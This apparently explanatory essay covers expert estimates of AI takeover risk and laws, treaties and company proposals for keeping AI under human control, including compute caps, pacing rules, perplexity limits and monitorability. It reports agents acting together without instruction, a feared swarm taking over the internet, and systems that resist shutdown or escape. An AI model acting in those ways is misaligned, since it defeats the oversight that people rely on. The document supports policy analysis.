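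Who answers can matter even more than how the question is phrased. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% to a similar question, asked before a public event at Harvard. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried already. The AI Impacts sample may have the opposite bias, because only 10% of those invited replied and staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less, are probably under-represented.

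Definitions explain some other striking numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, an amount a bad hurricane can cause. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was near 3%.

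The same institute had to correct a result from its later expert panel, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. It had reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress best matched the rapid scenario. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, could have given much the same answer.

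People who worry about AI aren't always pessimistic about it overall. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online, a small sample. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

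### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, later led safety work at the American government's AI agency, and is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In three lectures that November, speaking only for himself, he said the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems determine what happens on Earth and humans can no longer stop them.

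According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary of his view, Paul Christiano has also put the chance at one in three that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This is an estimate of what AI could do, whereas the coin flip is about what would happen if people raced ahead. Both estimates depend on what people do, and Christiano wants people to slow down because he thinks it would help.

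Christiano has no quantitative model behind these numbers (Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but said nobody knows how to estimate the chance (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)). The researcher Gary Marcus expects serious harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term (Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*). His view doesn't directly contradict Christiano's, because people could survive a takeover.

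### Why experts disagree

Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun and Yampolskiy as part of a larger study of where such disagreements begin. The study covered guests on Lex Fridman's podcast from 2018 to 2026. For each conclusion a guest reached about AI, the researchers used language models to list the supporting premises, including unstated ones, and sort them by type. They found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

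| Type of premise | Share of what speakers said | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Factual claims made up the largest share of the arguments but a much smaller share of the disagreement. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Optimists most often replied that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Some also argued that because people design AI, it would lack the drives that make evolved creatures dangerous. Evidence could eventually settle whether there is a credible near-term path. The argument about drives is harder to test safely, because a decisive test would require a machine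 powerful enough to do serious harm.

Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models may have missed some moral disagreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises. They also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts talked for months and likewise found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Those experts' views hardly converged, so identifying the source of a disagreement may not be enough to resolve it.

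The result also depends on the topic. Nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible, so people mostly argue about whether it will happen. Values played a larger part when the podcast's guests discussed AI companions, although that sample was small. The dispute over handover is probably more like the one about companions, since Amodei and Alexander could agree on how well an AI would govern and still disagree about whether people should let it.

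## Laws, treaties and company commitments that demand human control

An inspector could not enforce a law that said only that AI must stay under human control, though such a law would please most of the people in these polls. The law would also have to specify who must have control, over what, by what means, and how to check that they have it. Governments and companies have usually answered the first three questions better than the question of how to check.

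### A stop button in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants, judge creditworthiness or examine asylum claims. The company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They are also meant to remain aware of automation bias, although the clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice even after a warning.

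The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border work. The two checks may still not be independent, since both people know the system has already found a match.

Users must keep a system's logs for at least six months, and authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But for most of the listed uses, the builder assesses its own compliance. Article 14 also doesn't require overseers to catch any minimum share of a system's mistakes. The logs might show that a recruiter overruled the system in 2 cases out of 1,000, but not how many of its decisions she should have overruled.

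Nobody has to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment took effect six days earlier. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

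### Human judgment over weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each attack. It allows this flexibility because a ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. But the flexibility also means that two officers could reasonably disagree about whether a weapon complies.

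The directive is more precise about procedure. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Some human-supervised defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Congress has demanded yearly reports on which weapons the department approves and deploys. Otherwise the department mostly oversees itself, and it can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

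Diplomats have been discussing an international rule on autonomous weapons for over ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its members have accepted since 2019 that people must be responsible at all times for the use of these weapons, according to *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, Stern's report on the 2021 review conference. That principle does not specify which decisions a weapon may make.

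The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, with members giving a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any one of the 128 members can block a decision (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Russia's procedural objections had already forced several meetings that week to be cancelled (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

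Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside this forum, without the states that object, as happened with anti-personnel mines in 1997. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But a treaty made this way would not bind the military powers that matter most. Armies also have more reason to keep autonomous drones, which may win battles, than they had to keep blinding lasers, which were of little use to them.

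Compliance would also be hard to check. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can be physically identical to one that does not, and an army could switch from one to the other by changing the software. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Banning whole classes of weapon would spare inspectors from judging how carefully an operator had thought before each strike, but they would still need access to the software.

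The United States and China have agreed on one narrower point, the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their statement did not set out how to ensure human control or how either country could check the other. Agreeing was probably easy, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision.

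The statement also covers the decision to launch, but not the information a leader would base it on. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were coming, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would formally control the decision but might have little more to go on than the operator who presses a button when a light comes on. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States went further than the Lima statement and promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as to carrying it out.

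### Stopping short of superintelligence

None of these texts limits how capable an AI system may become. Aguirre proposes such a limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: high intelligence, generality (competence at many kinds of task) and autonomy (the ability to pursue goals without supervision). He wants companies to build tools that lack at least one of the three. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is intelligent but not general, and one that only answers questions is general but not very autonomous.

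He would enforce this partly through caps on computing. He suggests an initial limit of 10^27 calculations for training a system and 10^20 calculations per second for running it. A system running at the second limit would take about 116 days to reach the first. Governments would require developers to account for the computing they used. Because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, those companies could also build in hardware that stops large groups of chips from working without a valid licence.

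A cap on computing is easier to check than a rule about intelligence, but a fixed cap gets weaker with time. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After five years, a developer who stayed within the cap could build a system that would have needed 32 times the cap at the start. Regulators would have to lower the cap repeatedly, against the wishes of companies that had built products just below it. The body that issued the licences would also have great power over everyone else's AI, so it would need oversight too.

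Aguirre's second instrument is liability. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if nobody proved they had been careless, and a victim could claim the whole sum from any of the companies responsible. In some cases executives would be personally liable. Narrower tools would face milder rules, so a company could reduce its legal risk by building those instead. Liability would discourage many dangerous products even if no regulator understood them, but it would do little to deter a developer who expected to win a race for world power or who did not believe in the danger.

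The line between a tool and an agent may be the weakest part of the plan. A language model that only answers questions is passive, but a programmer can turn it into an agent with a short script that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out its answers. A rule that covered only model developers would not apply to that programmer, and one that covered every user would be much harder to enforce. The cap on running speed would help by limiting how powerful such an agent could be, whoever made it.

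The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice. The statement does not specify who would measure scientific agreement or public support, or how a government would recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded.

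Scientists might also be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without building it, in which case the ban would never end. Defenders of the ban can answer that weaker systems provide some of the evidence. They can also accept a permanent ban, since people should perhaps do without a technology that nobody can show to be safe without risking everyone's life.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, issued by another politically mixed coalition in March 2026, repeats the demand for a ban and adds more specific demands: off switches on powerful systems, liability for developers, and a prohibition on systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. Inspectors could test some of this, though a system that obeyed its off switch during a test might not obey it later. Autonomous self-improvement would be harder to judge. Anthropic has estimated that Claude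 leads 26% of its research under human supervision. People could disagree about whether that counts as autonomous improvement, and they would probably still disagree if the share rose to 60%.

Amodei objects to stopping for three reasons. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to forgo, and that companies can build it safely. The third reason is the weakest, because the signatories deny it and he has not proved it. The second is a weaker objection to Aguirre's proposal than to a general ban on AI, because Aguirre would keep narrow medical and scientific tools. How much the world would lose under Aguirre's proposal depends on whether those tools could find most of the cures that Amodei expects from more general systems.

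The first reason depends on whether countries could check one another. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026, people from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools that would help humanity pace automated AI development. It argues that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with rules on AI, as the superpowers did with nuclear arms. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the American government use its talks with China to prepare methods of verification, so that an agreement would be possible later. In both proposals this work still has to be done, so a government that signed a ban tomorrow would have to rely more on trust than the parties to the nuclear treaties did.

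### Continuing at a slower pace

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the industry to slow down without stopping. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed that many agents could work together on something nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He argued that even one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk.

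His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second may break antitrust law if competitors agree to slow down, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Altman said companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work on safety (KJLH, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*).

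Amodei also believes that a slowdown must not let China catch up. He supports restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions may protect the American lead, making it safer for American companies to slow down. They also make the third step harder, because China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

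His second essay, published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally, and publish serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block a release, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The other two principles are speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a general rule that capability must not advance faster than safety. He would apply this last rule by blocking the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

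The most specific speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The table uses invented building times to show how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each one had to help build the next.

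| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The rule slows development most when new generations can be built quickly, which is when it is most needed. If AI cut the building time from 90 days to 10, a company with no waiting period would build nine times as many generations a year, but one with a 90-day wait would build less than twice as many. With the voluntary 14-day wait, a company would build more than four times as many. The rule limits how often a company can build a new generation, but not how much more capable each one can be. Its effect also depends on what counts as "significantly more capable", because a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

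Delaying training gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the largest usual lead over Chinese companies. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although there may have been other reasons for the rise.

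Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. A leading company can gain from rules that keep its competitors behind it. Amodei's second essay partly answers this by asking for laws that would bind his own company. According to passages quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits.

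Laws would help only if inspectors had real power. thezvi supports all five principles but worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also finds that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, had most of its best evidence removed. If a company controls what evaluators can publish, they can warn the public about a danger only with its permission, even if they have seen everything. The law would therefore have to give evaluators a right to report to a regulator.

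### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They proposed two principles for standards that all the leading companies would share.

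The first is that there should be limits on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence becomes. Altman and Brockman think an AI far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if perfectly aligned. Such limits would go further than most safety policies, which restrict a model only if it seems dangerous or badly behaved. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

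Under the second principle, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main requirement at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning people can still tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Shared standards would also protect cautious companies from falling behind reckless ones. Altman and Brockman cited their own pause in September, which they said had put them at a real competitive disadvantage.

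They gave no numerical limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). OpenAI had been more specific about enforcement three years earlier, when its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, and that the world would probably need an international authority with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use.

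Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits at all (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is too harsh if the conditions for raising a limit are strict. A speed limit that a council may raise after repairing a road still restrains drivers until then, though it would restrain them much less if they decided when the road was good enough. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also allows its ban to end, but only if scientists and the public agree. OpenAI's leaders wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, but they proposed no procedure for deciding.

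### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit needs a unit. OpenAI's leaders favour perplexity, used alongside other tests. It measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. The model reads the text one *token* at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that really came next probabilities of p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

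log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A lower score means better predictions. In an invented example with three tokens, a model gives the right ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means that it was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* a week before the statement. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigned to the right token.

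| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4, which could reason step by step in writing | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A recent model that solved open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

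Small changes in perplexity have accompanied large changes in ability. Pachocki argues that ordinary tests become useless once models master them, while perplexity has remained informative for years. It is also useful to regulators because developers can measure it during training and stop before a model crosses a limit. He wants the industry to agree on a first limit and on a concrete advance in monitoring that developers must achieve before they pass it. One candidate for that advance is a successor to the programs that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

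But nobody knows where to put the limit. Pachocki admits that OpenAI could not have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because any text is partly unpredictable. He expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger increases in intelligence. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger increases in intelligence from one limit to the next.

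The score also misses much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. It covers *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that teaches it to reason through problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all the progress OpenAI made in between.

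Microsoft's head of AI has also said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One reason is that laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole document, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80, the second has one of 1.00. That 0.20 gap is nearly as large as the improvement of about 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open problems in mathematics. Measuring the score per character would fix this. A harder problem is that OpenAI measures its scores on its own private code, which its rivals can't use as a test and would not accept as a fair one. An independent body would need to keep a secret collection of texts and test every company's models on it. Otherwise,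 a company could report the score of a deliberately weakened copy.

Publishing the scores could do harm if no agreement follows. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race between teams, knowing how capable a rival was made an unregulated race more dangerous. OpenAI has now given its rivals that information, hoping to persuade them to accept a limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic, or the developers who release their models for anyone to download, would accept one. Once a model is on even one download site, later limits could be impossible to enforce on it.

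### Governments that refuse

President Trump has rejected such limits. Stanciuc reports that after Amodei's first essay, Trump complained of "negative forces" who raised things that would not happen, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he promised never to stifle the technology and said there would be no second place in the race with China (The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026)). The same day, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, the companies are to police themselves, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

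Trump's argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If the builder can't, the country that finishes first will be the first to lose control, and a lead over China will not help it. His position is stronger if control is fairly easy, because slowing down would then give up an advantage for little extra safety. So the disagreement is partly about how hard superintelligence would be to control, and a country that races to build it would find out only when it was too late to change course.

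Vice President JD Vance objected for a different reason. He found it suspicious that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse (KJLH). Large companies can often afford rules that would ruin smaller competitors, so this is a fair reason to examine who would gain from each rule, but a poor reason to have no rules at all. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would restrict the companies with the most capable models much more than a start-up years behind them.

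The administration accepts some control over AI. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to release its next model only to users the government had approved, and Trump signed an order for nominally voluntary reviews of new models (Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*). In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That would give one person the power that Article 14 or an international inspectorate would spread among many, with no way to tell whether that person was using it well.

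China's cooperation is doubtful too. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the state newspaper *Global Times* describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip restrictions makes that reading understandable. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though Trump said he had not wanted to do anything, because the United States was ahead. Either country could use the channel to warn the other that its own agents had escaped, but the agreement would not oblige either of them to slow down.
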